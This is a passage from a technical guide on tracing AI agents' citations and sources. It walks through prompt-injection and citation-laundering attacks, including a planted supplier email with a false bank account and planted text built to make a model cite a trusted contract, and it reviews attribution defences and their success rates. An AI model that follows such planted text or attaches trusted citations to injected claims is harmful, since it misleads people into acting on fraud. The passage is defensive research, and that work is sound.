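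APPA's branches are a small version of such a hand-off, and labels pass both ways between a branch and the main conversation. A new branch starts with the main conversation's label, because with a clean label it could return confidential text copied from the conversation as if it were harmless. Approvals don't pass either way, and each is valid only for one exact call, so approval of a payment to 4417 can't be reused for a payment to 9052.

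Agents also hand information over through shared documents. In another attack by Shim and colleagues, an outsider emails the agent and asks it to reply only with the word "completed", while the request for the private details appears on a shared Notion page. A defence that tracks consent within one conversation doesn't connect the email to that request. This attack and two others leaked 43.8–75.6% of private items against a defence written entirely in the prompt, compared with 1.9–3.0% for the attacks it was designed to stop. FLOWSEAL, which attaches labels to records rather than to a conversation, kept leaks to 0–3.3% across all the simulated tests.

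These attacks target privacy, but a source can get lost in the same way. One agent reads S3 in the mailbox and writes 9052 on a shared page. Another agent reads the page and cites it, correctly, as an internal document. To prevent this, the runtime has to store the label with the page. If the page's software has no field for a label, the runtime can keep the label in the provenance store under the page's address and a hash of the text. A hash of the whole page stops matching after any edit, so hashing each paragraph is better.

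If the other agent belongs to a different company, the receiving runtime cannot observe what that agent read. It should treat the label like a sender field from an outside tool server and store it only as that agent's report. For anything important, it can request the original items and create its own records for them.

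## Attaching citations to the answer in code

When the agent writes its answer, the runtime already has a provenance record for every item in the context. It still has to link each sentence to the right records. The table lists five designs for this, starting with the one that relies most on the model.

| Design | What the model supplies | Omission | Substitution | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
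| Free-text citation | The whole citation | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Marker checked against this run's handles | A handle | Leaves it | Leaves it | Stops it in links, but not in prose |
| Exact quotation found in the stored text | A handle and a quotation | Leaves it | Stops some cases, if the quotation has to contain the claim's details | Stops it, including invented passages |
| Citation assigned after the answer | Only the answer | Reduces it | Reduces it, except where sources read alike | Stops it, if the process can only choose logged items |
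| List of everything read | Nothing | Stops it for every item the runtime logged | Leaves it | Stops it in the list |

None of the five stops a correct citation of planted content, because that citation is accurate.

### Free text and checked markers

In a free-text citation, the model writes the source's name, for example "according to the signed contract". The runtime has no handle to look up, so someone has to search for the source afterwards. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) measures how well such a search works for academic references, which are fairly easy to check because public databases list most papers. A program looked up each reference in two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and classed it as existing, fabricated or unresolved. In a manual check of 100 references, its label was correct for 97% of those classed as existing and 88% of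 those classed as fabricated, but only 43% of those classed as unresolved. Even a perfect lookup would only establish that a paper exists, and the agent may never have read it.

When an answer uses markers, code has to check each handle against the list the runtime issued in that run. OpenAI tells developers in its citation guide to validate citations before displaying them, but the guide's sample parser accepts any identifier made of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. A developer who copies only the parser still has to write the check.

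The guide also recommends that a source keep the same identifier across runs, and warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors. Keeping the same identifier conflicts with using fresh random ones to resist forgery. A runtime can keep OpenAI's marker format, put a random identifier inside it, and store the permanent identifier in the provenance record.

Even a perfect handle check does not stop a model from substituting one source for another, as the phantom references in Copilot showed. Citing smaller units of text makes a wrong citation easier to notice. OpenAI recommends citing blocks, such as one paragraph of a contract, because whole documents are imprecise and line numbers are harder for the model to get right.

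### Matching a quotation to the stored text

The third design asks the model for a handle and a short quotation. Code then looks for the quotation in the stored copy of that item:

```
cite(claim, handle, quotation):
    record = handles issued in this run[handle]
    if there is no record: reject
    bytes = stored copy for record
    if SHA-256(bytes) ≠ record.hash: reject
    if quotation has fewer than 4 words: reject
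    position = find quotation in bytes
    if there is no position: reject
    render claim, quotation, record.origin, position
```

The hash check detects any change to the stored copy since the item arrived. Quotations need a minimum length because an empty quotation, or the word "the", would match almost any document.

Suppose the supplier's contract contains the sentences "Payments go to the account ending in 4417" and "Invoices are payable within 30 days", and the attacker's email contains "Our new account ends in 9052". The procedure gives these results:

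| Claim | Cited item | Quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account ends in 4417 | Contract | "Payments go to the account ending in 4417" | Renders |
| The account ends in 9052 | Contract | "Payments go to the account ending in 9052" | Rejects, because the contract doesn't contain these words |
| The account ends in 9052 | A handle the runtime never issued | "We confirm the supplier's new account" | Rejects, because there is no record |
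| The account ends in 9052 | Email | "Our new account ends in 9052" | Renders, although the claim is false |
| The account ends in 9052 | Contract | "Invoices are payable within 30 days" | Renders, although the claim is false and the contract doesn't support it |

In the fourth case, the answer accurately cites the attacker's email, and the employee can recognise the problem if the display shows the true sender. The last case is worse because the contract appears to support the attacker's number. The procedure checks the quotation against the source but not against the claim, so any genuine sentence from the contract will pass.

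For claims with exact values, code can also require every number, date and address in the claim to appear in the quotation, which would reject the last case. A claim such as "the supplier has changed its bank" contains no value to compare, so it needs a separate check that the quotation supports it. A quotation can also mislead by leaving words out. If the contract said "Do not use the account ending in 9052", the last five words would pass both tests. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences prevents this kind of omission.

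Exact matching rejects some genuine quotations, because text from a PDF may contain extra line breaks or a different kind of quotation mark. One remedy is to accept approximate matches. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges how original a research paper is and verifies the model's quotations this way. Code splits the quotation and the source into words and punctuation marks and computes 2M/T, where M is the number that match and T is the total in both texts. The system accepts a quotation if a confidence score based on this matching exceeds 0.6. It withdraws any verdict that relied on a rejected quotation, which is a sensible rule for citations too.

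But approximate matching is dangerous when one word matters. The false quotation in the second row of the table has eight words and differs from the contract's sentence only in the number. The ratio is 2 × 7 / 16, or about 0.88, well above 0.6. A safer method is to standardize line breaks, spaces and quotation marks in both texts and then require an exact match.

### What the providers' interfaces return

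In Anthropic's citations feature, the model points to a passage and code copies it, so no quotation matching is needed. The developer supplies documents and turns citations on. The interface splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model marks the ones it wants to cite in an internal format. Code converts each mark into a document number, a location and a "cited_text" field that holds the source's own words. The location is a range of characters in plain text or a range of pages in a PDF.

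The model therefore can't invent a passage. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents, and Anthropic's example code for developers includes a similar guarantee. The current documentation describes the same mechanism but no longer has that sentence. It warns that when a developer asks for several values, the interface doesn't guarantee a citation for each. Neither version guarantees that the cited passage supports the claim.

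Several details of the feature matter for a runtime that has to resist manipulation:

- A prompt that asks for nothing but JSON can leave the answer with few or no citations, and the request still succeeds. Planted text that got the model to answer in JSON might have the same effect, so code should count the citations and treat a missing one as a failure.
- The model can't cite a scanned PDF without extractable text. If the supplier's contract is a scan, the email is citable and the contract isn't.
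- Each citation repeats the document's title as the developer supplied it. If the runtime uses an email's subject line as the title, the attacker has written the name of the source. Code should use the document number to look up the provenance record instead.
- The feature doesn't work with Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

OpenAI's web search tool returns the answer with a list of annotations. Each contains a page's web address and title and marks where the cited part of the answer starts and ends, but it doesn't include the passage on the page that supports the claim. OpenAI describes these citations as the most relevant references, so they may not include every page that affected the answer. Developers have to request a separate field, "sources", which lists every address the model consulted. OpenAI notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations.

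Google's Gemini interface now returns annotations in almost the same form, also without the source's words. In Google's sample code, the variable "cited_text" holds the sentence from the answer, while Anthropic uses that name for the sentence from the source. A developer who confused the two could display the model's sentence as evidence for itself.

Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* describes an older Google format that has one list of retrieved sources and another that links parts of the answer to them. For documents from a company's own collection, an entry can include the retrieved text, but for web pages it has only an address, a title and a domain. The field for each link's confidence has been empty since Gemini 2.5. Positions in the answer are in bytes, and a letter such as "ü" takes two, so code that counts characters would attach citations after it to the wrong words.

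With OpenAI's and Google's web search, the provider fetches the pages and the company's runtime never receives their full text. The runtime can't store a copy or check a quotation against the page, and has to trust the provider's list of addresses as it would trust any outside tool server. Fetching the same address again doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker's site can return a different page the second time. For payments and other serious decisions, the runtime should fetch the pages itself and pass them to the model as documents.

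### Assigning citations after the answer

A separate process can add the citations once the answer is finished, so the model that writes the answer has no citation markers to misuse. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for citing external material, puts 18% of those methods in this group. It defines this process as a search for new evidence that fits the finished answer. An agent's runtime should restrict the search to items the agent read, or it may cite a good source that the agent didn't use to write the answer.

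*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets. Adding citations afterwards gave high coverage with competitive accuracy. Citing while writing was more precise but left more claims without a source. For both approaches, the quality of the search for sources mattered most.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes such a process as a commercial service. The developer sends a finished answer and up to 200 passages. The service treats each sentence as one claim and returns the passages that support it, normally in under half a second. By default, it includes a citation only if its confidence in that citation is at least 0.6. A sentence that is only partly right gets no citation. In Google's example, passages about the film *Titanic* name Kate Winslet as its star, but the service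 returns no citation for the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet".

Another of Google's examples contains either a mistake by the service or an error in the documentation. The sentence "It was released in 1997" has a citation to a passage that gives only the year of the shipwreck, 1912, although the other passage contains the release date. The service still gives the answer an overall score of 0.99.

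The developer can attach an author to each passage, which affects the score. If the author of a passage about Toronto is Wikipedia, a sentence that attributes the same fact to the Government of Ontario scores lower. This could catch false attributions in the model's prose, provided the author comes from the provenance record. If the author came from a signature inside an email, the service would confirm the attacker's claim.

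In the supplier example, the code would probably cite the email for an answer of 9052, since no other item contains that number. This is an advantage over markers, because an instruction to cite the contract has no effect on code that only compares texts. However, the code could cite the contract for an answer of 4417 even if the model took the number from the database.

The advantage is smaller if the separate process is itself an agent. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which one group of agents does the research and a separate CitationAgent then reads the report and the documents to place the citations. Text planted in those documents can reach the CitationAgent as well as the research agents, although Anthropic writes that this step ensures proper attribution.

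### Window matching in LMLineage

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, built a process that compares texts by meaning without calling the agent's model again. It runs beside the agent and handles each sentence of the output as follows:

1. It represents every word in the sentence and in each document as an embedding, and measures how similar each pair of words is.
2. In each document, it looks for the window, a continuous run of words, that best matches the sentence.
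3. It makes one embedding for the whole sentence and one for each document's best window, and compares them.
4. It assigns the sentence to the document whose window is most similar.
5. It uses the similarity as the confidence and assigns the rest to the model's own knowledge.

The score for a window w in step 2 is

score(w) = (average, over the words of the sentence, of the highest similarity to any word in w) × √(length of w)

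Taken literally, this formula would always choose the whole document, because adding words never lowers the average and always increases the length. The program must therefore limit the window in some other way. Hou and colleagues say the window is typically about as long as the sentence.

Window matching was tested against line matching, which compares the output sentence with every sentence in every document. Window matching was right for 66–79% of sentences, depending on the model that wrote the answers, and line matching for 41–57%. Window matching was also faster, taking 12–15 seconds per case compared with 206–355.

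Line matching did worse because the sources differed greatly in length. A typical case had a web page with 1,000 to 6,000 sentences and a user's question with two or three. The best score among several thousand sentences is often high by chance, so line matching credited the web page too often. Window matching takes only one candidate from each document. An attacker with a single long page therefore gains less, but one who can place many documents in the context would still get many candidates.

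These figures are weak evidence that the system names the right source. A sentence counted as correct if LMLineage identified its type of source (the user's prompt, the web or the model itself), so the test didn't measure whether LMLineage could tell the contract from the email. A language model proposed the labels, which cover 71 sentences from ten Chinese question-and-answer cases, and a person then reviewed them. Hou and colleagues also had three other models answer the same questions and scored the new answers against the original labels, but they don't explain how they matched the new sentences to those labels. In simulated sessions of 3 to 40 turns, accuracy was only 55–63%.

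The confidence values aren't reliable enough to show to users. For the type of source, they differed from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average, compared with 9–10 points for line matching. A sentence marked "72% user prompt" is 72% similar to part of the prompt, which doesn't mean that 72% of its content came from the prompt.

Hou and colleagues tested no attacks. They leave security out of scope and list robustness to adversaries as future work. They do include a demonstration that traces a destructive command to a poisoned web page, but the page's author wasn't trying to evade the tracing.

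### Copying a trusted source's wording

An attacker who knows that code compares texts can write text that exploits the comparison. Suppose the answer is "Payments go to the account ending in 9052". Its score, using the word ratio from the quotation example, is about 0.88 against the contract's sentence and only 0.43 against the email's "Our new account ends in 9052". A matcher based on words alone would cite the contract as the source of the attacker's number.

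The attacker benefits when the answer resembles the trusted source more than it resembles the email. The attacker could quote the contract's sentence accurately and give the new number elsewhere in the email. If the model then puts the new number into the quoted sentence, the contract and the email match the answer equally well, and a rule that breaks ties in favor of trusted sources would cite the contract. Changing the number within the copied sentence would backfire, because the email would then match the answer exactly.

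Embeddings may make this easier. Hou and colleagues replaced 75% of the words in a text at random, and its embedding similarity to the original fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. They consider this a strength because models paraphrase heavily. But the result also suggests that changing one account number would hardly affect the score.

Copying can also help an attacker get cited for true statements. A web page might repeat a manufacturer's manual word for word and add one harmful recommendation. A matcher could then cite that page for the sentences from the manual, which makes the rest of the page look reliable. Exact quotation has the same problem, since the words appear in both sources and the check passes for either handle. Khan and Bhuyan's results suggest that a model that chooses the handle itself is also more likely to choose a source with copied words.

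Code can reduce these risks by comparing exact values separately from the wording and by searching every stored item for the matched passage. If several items contain it, the interface should list them all with their true origins. Nobody seems to have published how often copied wording defeats LMLineage or Google's service.

### The reading list and the display

The runtime can use the provenance records to list everything the agent read, without any decision by the model, and display the list even if the answer cites nothing. In the Slack AI attack, such a list would have included the attacker's message, which the answer did not cite. OpenAI's "sources" field is a version of this list for web searches, but a company's runtime also has to list emails, files, memory entries and the results of other tools.

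A full list can be too long to check easily, since an agent may read hundreds of pages and an attacker can lengthen the list by getting the agent to read more. The runtime could put the cited items first, then uncited items from outside the company, then everything else. It can also search all the items for values that conflict with the answer. In the supplier example, the employee would see the contract under "Cited" and, just below it, an uncited email from finance@supplier-billing.example that lists a different account.

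Citations and the reading list belong in a part of the screen that the model can't write to. If the answer can contain formatting, the model can write a numbered link that looks like one the runtime added. The runtime should therefore remove links from the model's text or display them as plain addresses. This is harder when an interface mixes citations into the answer, as xAI's does by default with numbered links. If a developer turns those links off, the separate list of sources doesn't show which part of the answer each source belongs to.

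Each citation should show the source's true address, not just the page's title, because whoever controls the page writes the title. The address a provider returns may be a redirect. In an example from Firebase (2025), Google's platform for app developers, the links for two news sources both point to a Google address. The real sites appear only in the title field, though Google's current Gemini documentation shows direct addresses. For a redirect, the citation should show the full domain of the final address in the provenance record.

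A claim without a source also has to look different from one with a source, and a small number at the end isn't enough, because a reader can easily miss its absence. Google's grounding service distinguishes a sentence that needs no source, such as "Here is what I found", from one it checked without finding support, so an interface could leave the first unmarked and put "no source found" beside the second. The same label suits a claim whose quotation the runtime rejected. If the runtime only deleted the failed citation, the employee would see 9052 in the same plain text as the rest of the answer.

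## Checking that the cited source supports the claim and caused it

An exact quotation from a logged source can still be unrelated to the claim beside it, so the runtime also has to check whether the source supports the claim and whether it influenced the answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a claim, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a passage and states something false, a contributive method can find that passage, while a corroborative method may find nothing because no passage supports the statement.

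### Laundering a citation with one planted source

Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, studies citation laundering by an attacker who controls a single source. In the supplier example, the email would make the agent answer 9052 and cite the trusted contract, while the contract and the database entry stay in the context. The attack has to meet three conditions:

- *Retrieval.* The search has to return the attacker's text. In a collection of about 500 documents, passages written by a language model reached the top five results 97% of the time, and single planted sentences 26–39%. A real mailbox or the web contains far more competing text.
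- *Generation.* The model has to give the wrong answer although honest sources contradict it. Guo had another language model write an encyclopedia-style passage that states the falsehood as fact, tried several versions on the target model and kept the first that worked. This took about three queries per question.
- *Citation.* The model has to attach the trusted source's marker to the wrong answer.

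The position of a source and the markers near it both affect what the model cites. With no attack, Guo's reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. Moving the trusted source from first to second place raised the laundering rate from 0.03 to 0.13 for one version of the attack and from 0.06 to 0.11 for another. A marker inside the planted text also makes the model more likely to write that marker. Guo's main version, the hybrid attack, therefore adds one statement containing the trusted source's marker to the planted passage. The attack contains no instruction that a filter could detect. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, doesn't expose it either, since the planted passages scored about 12, close to the 10 of ordinary text.

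The runtime controls both the source markers and the order of the sources. Guo's sources have the predictable markers S1 to S3, and random ones would stop an attacker from writing a valid marker in advance. Shuffling the sources would remove the advantage of position. These changes would probably reduce laundering but not end it. A planted sentence with no marker still laundered 33 of 100 answers on Qwen3-4B, although the trusted source was in the favourable position in that test.

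### More wrong answers than laundered ones

Guo tested six open-weight models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions each from MultiModalQA and HotpotQA, whose answers combine information from several documents. Each question came with three fixed sources, and the attacker replaced one of them. The laundering rate is the share of responses that contain the attacker's answer and cite the trusted source, so a rate of 0.13 means 13 of 100 responses. The table gives the results on MultiModalQA.

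| Model | Cites the trusted source, no attack | Wrong answers, hybrid attack | Laundered, hybrid attack | Laundered, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (reference) | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

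On the reference model, the hybrid attack raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 1% to 68%, but laundering reached only 13%. The model cited the trusted source in 25% of answers both with and without the attack. If its answers and citations were unrelated, laundering would occur by chance in 17% of answers (0.68 × 0.25). The attack appears to have changed the model's answers without steering its citations. A model that cites carelessly will launder some of the falsehoods it repeats, even if the attacker has no control over its citations.

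With Gemma-4-E4B, by contrast, the hybrid attack raised citations of the trusted source from 36% to 69%. The highest laundering rate, 0.84, came from ordinary prompt injection, where the planted text contained explicit instructions for what Gemma should answer and cite.

Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites, and calls Gemma the most citation-prone model tested. The table does little to support that conclusion, beyond the fact that a model that never cites can't launder. Without an attack, three other models cited the trusted source more often than Gemma, but all three laundered less.

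On HotpotQA, up to 13% of answers counted as laundered even without an attack, because the models sometimes gave the attacker's chosen answer on their own. Guo did not test the much larger models behind commercial agents.

### Checking support by entailment

A support checker usually tests whether the cited passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The contract gives an account number ending in 4417, so it doesn't entail "The account ends in 9052", and the citation fails the check.

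An accurate support checker would reject every laundered citation, because such citations lack support by Guo's definition. Guo argues that support checking still can't solve the problem because the checker reads only the cited source. The checker can't identify the attacker's source or distinguish an attack from a careless citation, but it doesn't need to do either to warn the employee. In Guo's test, a separate language model acting as the checker accepted 2 of 13 answers laundered by the hybrid attack and 1 of 13 laundered by explicit instructions.

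In practice, the checker raised many false alarms, rejecting 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack (a false-positive rate of 0.59). Guo found that the errors were concentrated in sentences that only give the source of information and contain no fact to check. Skipping these sentences would help the attacker, because the statement added in the hybrid attack has much the same form. It would be safer to attach the citation to the claim it refers to and check that claim.

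Some of the other rejections may come from questions whose answers combine facts from two documents. Neither document entails such an answer alone, so the checker should read all the cited sources together. The reference model also matched the correct answer on only 46 of the 100 questions, so some of the rejections were probably correct, although Guo counts all 29 citations as legitimate. The 0.59 figure comes from one strict checker on one small model's answers and shouldn't be taken as the error rate of support checking in general.

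Other checkers differ from Guo's in ways that could reduce false alarms. Google's grounding service identifies sentences that need no source. Guo describes CiteEval, a 2025 method that scores a citation on a graded scale against everything the system retrieved. Guo also describes CiteFix, from the same year, which replaces a citation with the most similar retrieved source, and warns that this replacement can make an attacker's answer look correctly sourced. For the answer 9052, however, CiteFix would probably switch the citation from the contract to the email, which would help the employee if the display showed who sent the email.

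The checker should read the stored original rather than a summary. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the similar term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with a machine-written summary as support from the original source. If a compacted note merges the contract with the email, the claim about 9052 may match the note even if the cited source doesn't support it.

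### Measuring influence by removing a source

Guo measures a source's influence by removing it and comparing the model's probabilities for the answer before and after:

influence(i) = KL( p(answer | all sources) ‖ p(answer | all sources except i) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Guo adds it up over the tokens of the answer and leaves out the citation markers, so that only the content counts. The causal citation gap compares the most influential source with the cited one:

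gap = largest influence of any source − influence of the cited source

To calculate this for the supplier example, suppose the model can give only two answers. With all three items in the context, it gives 9052 with 90% probability and 4417 with 10% probability. These probabilities and the other values in the table are invented.

| Removed item | Probability of 9052 | Probability of 4417 | Influence of the item |
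|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry S1 | 95% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Contract S2 | 95% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Email S3 | 2% | 98% | 3.20 |

For the email, the calculation is 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.02) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.98) = 3.20. If the agent answers 9052 and cites the contract, the gap is 3.20 − 0.02 = 3.18. If it cites the email, the gap is zero, although the answer is false in both cases.

### Did the planted source cause every wrong answer?

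Guo writes in the abstract that removing sources confirmed the planted one as the cause "in every measured case". Only one of the paper's two sets of measurements supports this.

The first measures how much the log-likelihood of the attacker's answer falls when a source is missing. Guo applied it to 20 wrong answers from each of five versions of the attack, and the planted source had the most influence in all 100. The hybrid attack was not among the five. The sign in the paper's formula contradicts its description of the measure, but the reported values fit the description.

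The second covers only laundered answers. It apparently uses the KL measure, since Guo's definition of laundering does. The planted source had the most influence in 8 of 13 laundered answers under explicit instructions, 2 of 6 with a single planted sentence, and 5 of 13 under the hybrid attack. In 7 of the 13 hybrid cases, the cited source had the most influence. Requiring the planted source to have the most influence therefore cuts the hybrid attack's laundering rate from 0.13 to 0.05.

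Both results can be right because the methods measure different things. Suppose the agent writes, "Under the contract signed in March, payments go to the account ending in 9052." Removing the contract could change most of the sentence, while removing the email might change only the four digits. The contract could then be the main influence by the KL measure, and the gap could be zero, even though the false number came from the email.

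The employee needs to know where the number came from, so the targeted measure fits better. Guo uses KL to avoid assuming which answer the attacker wants. But a runtime can avoid that assumption too, by measuring the influence on whatever number the answer contains, true or false. Guo suggests, as future work, limiting the measure to the answer's factual content.

### A defence based on the gap

Guo's defence runs the model once with all k sources and then once with each source left out in turn, which takes k + 1 passes. It flags an answer if the gap is above a threshold set using answers produced without an attack. It then removes the most influential source and has the model answer again.

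On the reference model, the defence caught 77% of the answers laundered by explicit instructions and flagged 6% of other answers with citations. This reduced the laundering rate from 13% to 3%. Against the hybrid attack, it caught only 46%, with 15% false positives, and the laundering rate fell from 13% to 7%. The defence could not flag seven of the 13 answers laundered by the hybrid attack because the cited source had the most influence on them, which made the gap zero. Accuracy without an attack stayed the same.

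The defence was of little use on models that cite often. Many answers from Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini had large gaps even without an attack. A threshold high enough to accept those answers caught no laundering, while a threshold of zero gave false-positive rates between 0.28 and 0.45.

An attacker who knows about the defence can do better. Guo added a short quotation from the trusted source to the planted passage, which made that source more influential. The defence still caught about the same share of laundered answers (0.43), but the laundering rate without the defence rose from 0.13 to 0.21. With the defence, the rate was 0.12, nearly as high as the original attack's rate without it.

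Automatically removing a source is also risky, because a false alarm can remove a legitimate one. For bank details, the runtime could instead show the employee the flagged source and its origin. Companies that use a closed model usually can't calculate the gap, because it requires the model's full probabilities for each token, which providers generally don't return.

### When two sources carry the same claim

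Guo's attacker controls only one source. Suppose the attacker sends a second email, S4, from a different address with the same account number. With both emails in the context, the model gives 9052 with a probability of 95%. Removing either email alone lowers the probability only to 90%, because the other remains, so each email has an influence of only 0.02. If removing the contract raises the probability to 98%, the contract also has an influence of 0.02, and the agent can cite it for 9052 with a gap of about zero.

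Removing both emails lowers the probability to 2%, which gives them a joint influence of 3.52. Removing one source at a time misses this joint influence. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measured the same failure in prompt injection and poisoned search results, usually with five planted copies. They used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for a wrong answer. Removing one passage at a time found only 13–34% of the malicious passages, while their own method found 77–89%.

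Honest sources overlap too, and a fact the model learned in training acts like another copy that the runtime can't remove. Common tests can hide this problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a standard score that measures how much less likely the answer becomes when the highest-ranked sources are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if only one source is removed, leave-one-out gets the best possible score by definition. It gets that score even when another copy of the fact keeps the drop tiny.

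Test sets can also leave out difficult cases. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that masks parts of a document to find the source of an answer, and drops ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 78 of the 115 questions whose fact appeared once, but only 11 of the 30 whose fact also appeared elsewhere.

*Shapley values* handle copies better. To compute them, a program adds the sources to an empty context one at a time, in many orders, and averages how much each source raises the probability of the answer. With two identical emails, whichever is added before the other gets nearly all the credit for 9052. Each is added before the other in half the orders, so each gets about half the credit on average, while the contract gets almost none. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of sources, so in practice the program tries only a sample.

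The provenance records allow a remedy that takes less computation. The runtime can remove every item from outside the company in a single run and see whether the answer changes. This would expose S3 and S4 together, even if they came from unrelated addresses. It wouldn't help if the attacker had also put a copy in the shared folder and the record listed only the folder as its origin.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

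ContextCite removes random sets of sources instead of single ones. It fits a simple equation to the results:

logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and v is 1 for a source still in the context and 0 for a removed one. The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), converts probabilities to a scale with no upper or lower limit. Each weight w is the source's score, and the fitting method sets most weights to zero because few sources usually matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Copies affect this method less because some runs leave out all of them, but an equation that adds separate effects can't fully represent "either email is enough".

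TracLLM divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them in half and repeats until each group contains a single passage. With Shapley values, it can also identify passages that affect the output only in combination, such as an email that refers to "the account in the attachment" and the attachment itself.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token of the answer draws on each token of the context. It averages the five highest weights in each passage, because most of the others are noise. Identical passages split the model's attention between them, so *AttnTrace* repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages and therefore less likely to include several copies.

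The table compares methods on the AttnTrace tests, which used Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets. The contexts contained several copies of the attack, and each method returned five passages.

| Method | Access needed | Malicious passages found | Seconds per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | Text only | 16–74% | 1–3 | Planted instructions can mislead it |
| Removing one passage at a time | Probability of the answer | 13–34% | 19–464 | Copies |
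| Testing each passage alone | Probability of the answer | 75–87% | 2–5 | Passages that work only together |
| Shapley values, sampled | Probability of the answer | 55–82% | 108–1,043 | Cost |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | Probability of the answer | 60–83% | 102–648 | Cost, and effects that don't add up |
| TracLLM | Probability of the answer, or text only in a variant | 77–89% | 96–645 | Cost |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | 78–96% | 6–44 | Needs the model's weights or a stand-in |

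Testing each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM on most datasets and took a few seconds. In the prompt injection tests, several methods missed passages partly because there were often more than five to find.

AttnTrace also worked against attacks designed to evade it. It still found every malicious passage behind a successful attack when the attacker optimised the planted text to draw little attention. When the attacker split an instruction into four pieces spread through the context, it found 77–87%. Naming ten passages instead of five raised that to 88–98%, but more than half of the named passages were then harmless. To trace a closed model's answer, the researchers ran AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B with that answer. In one test, this found 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers. However, this method only shows which text would have influenced Llama. That is enough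 for an obvious attack but may not show which of two legitimate sources GPT-5 used.

RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), traces poisoned documents in retrieval systems. In the AttnTrace comparison, it did about as well as AttnTrace on standard attacks but poorly on instructions split across texts, because it scores each text separately. *MaxShapley* (2025) estimates Shapley-style credit using a language model as the scorer, which planted text could also manipulate.

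In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each token with less computation. For an error of ε, the number of model calls is proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε, however long the context is. The guarantee requires the model's output to change smoothly as the weight given to each token falls, and the method needs access to gradients. They tested it on a model with one billion parameters. It still estimates the effect of removing one item at a time, so it has the same problem with copies.

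Most of these security tests start after someone has noticed a bad answer. For this reason, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences in retrieval systems, classifies ContextCite, TracLLM and AttnTrace as traceback defences. But an agent has to decide whether to trust an answer before anyone knows that it is wrong. A ranking helps the agent decide only if the runtime compares it with the citation and the provenance records.

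### Answering again from the cited source alone

A runtime can also give the model only the cited source and ask the question again. Given only the contract, the model should answer 4417, so the citation for 9052 fails. This takes one extra call, however many sources the agent read. The attacker can't defeat the check by sending more copies of the email, because the new call contains none of them. When the answers are exact values, such as account numbers, code can compare them without access to the model's probabilities.

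The test has two weaknesses. It rejects an answer that rests on two sources if the agent cites only one, so the call should include every source cited for that claim. And if the model learned a fact in training, it may give the same answer without using the source, which a run with no sources would reveal. Guo did not test this approach. The results for testing each passage alone suggest that it could work, but they measured how well a method finds planted text, not how often it wrongly rejects an honest citation.

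Asking the model where its answer came from is a weaker check. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whether or not the document in its context is relevant. The model attributes the answer to the document when the document is relevant and to its own knowledge when it isn't. These reports are generated text, just as citation markers are.

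For the supplier question, the runtime could check support and answer again from the cited source every time, because both take little compute. If either check fails, TracLLM or AttnTrace can look for the passage that caused the answer, and the provenance record shows who sent it. Even if the agent cites the email for 9052 and both checks pass, the company's rule on bank details from outside should still stop the payment.

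## Keeping the source log complete and tamper-evident

Every check on a citation depends on the provenance records. If the record for the supplier's email S3 is missing, someone investigating a payment to the account ending in 9052 finds only the contract and the database entry. The runtime therefore also needs an audit log, a chronological list of everything the agent read and did, in which each entry points to a provenance record.

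### Logging the read itself

The component that performs a read should write the log entry at that moment. For S3, that component is the part of the runtime that calls the mail tool. A log based on the model's report, or on the citations in its answer, would be as easy to manipulate as the answer.

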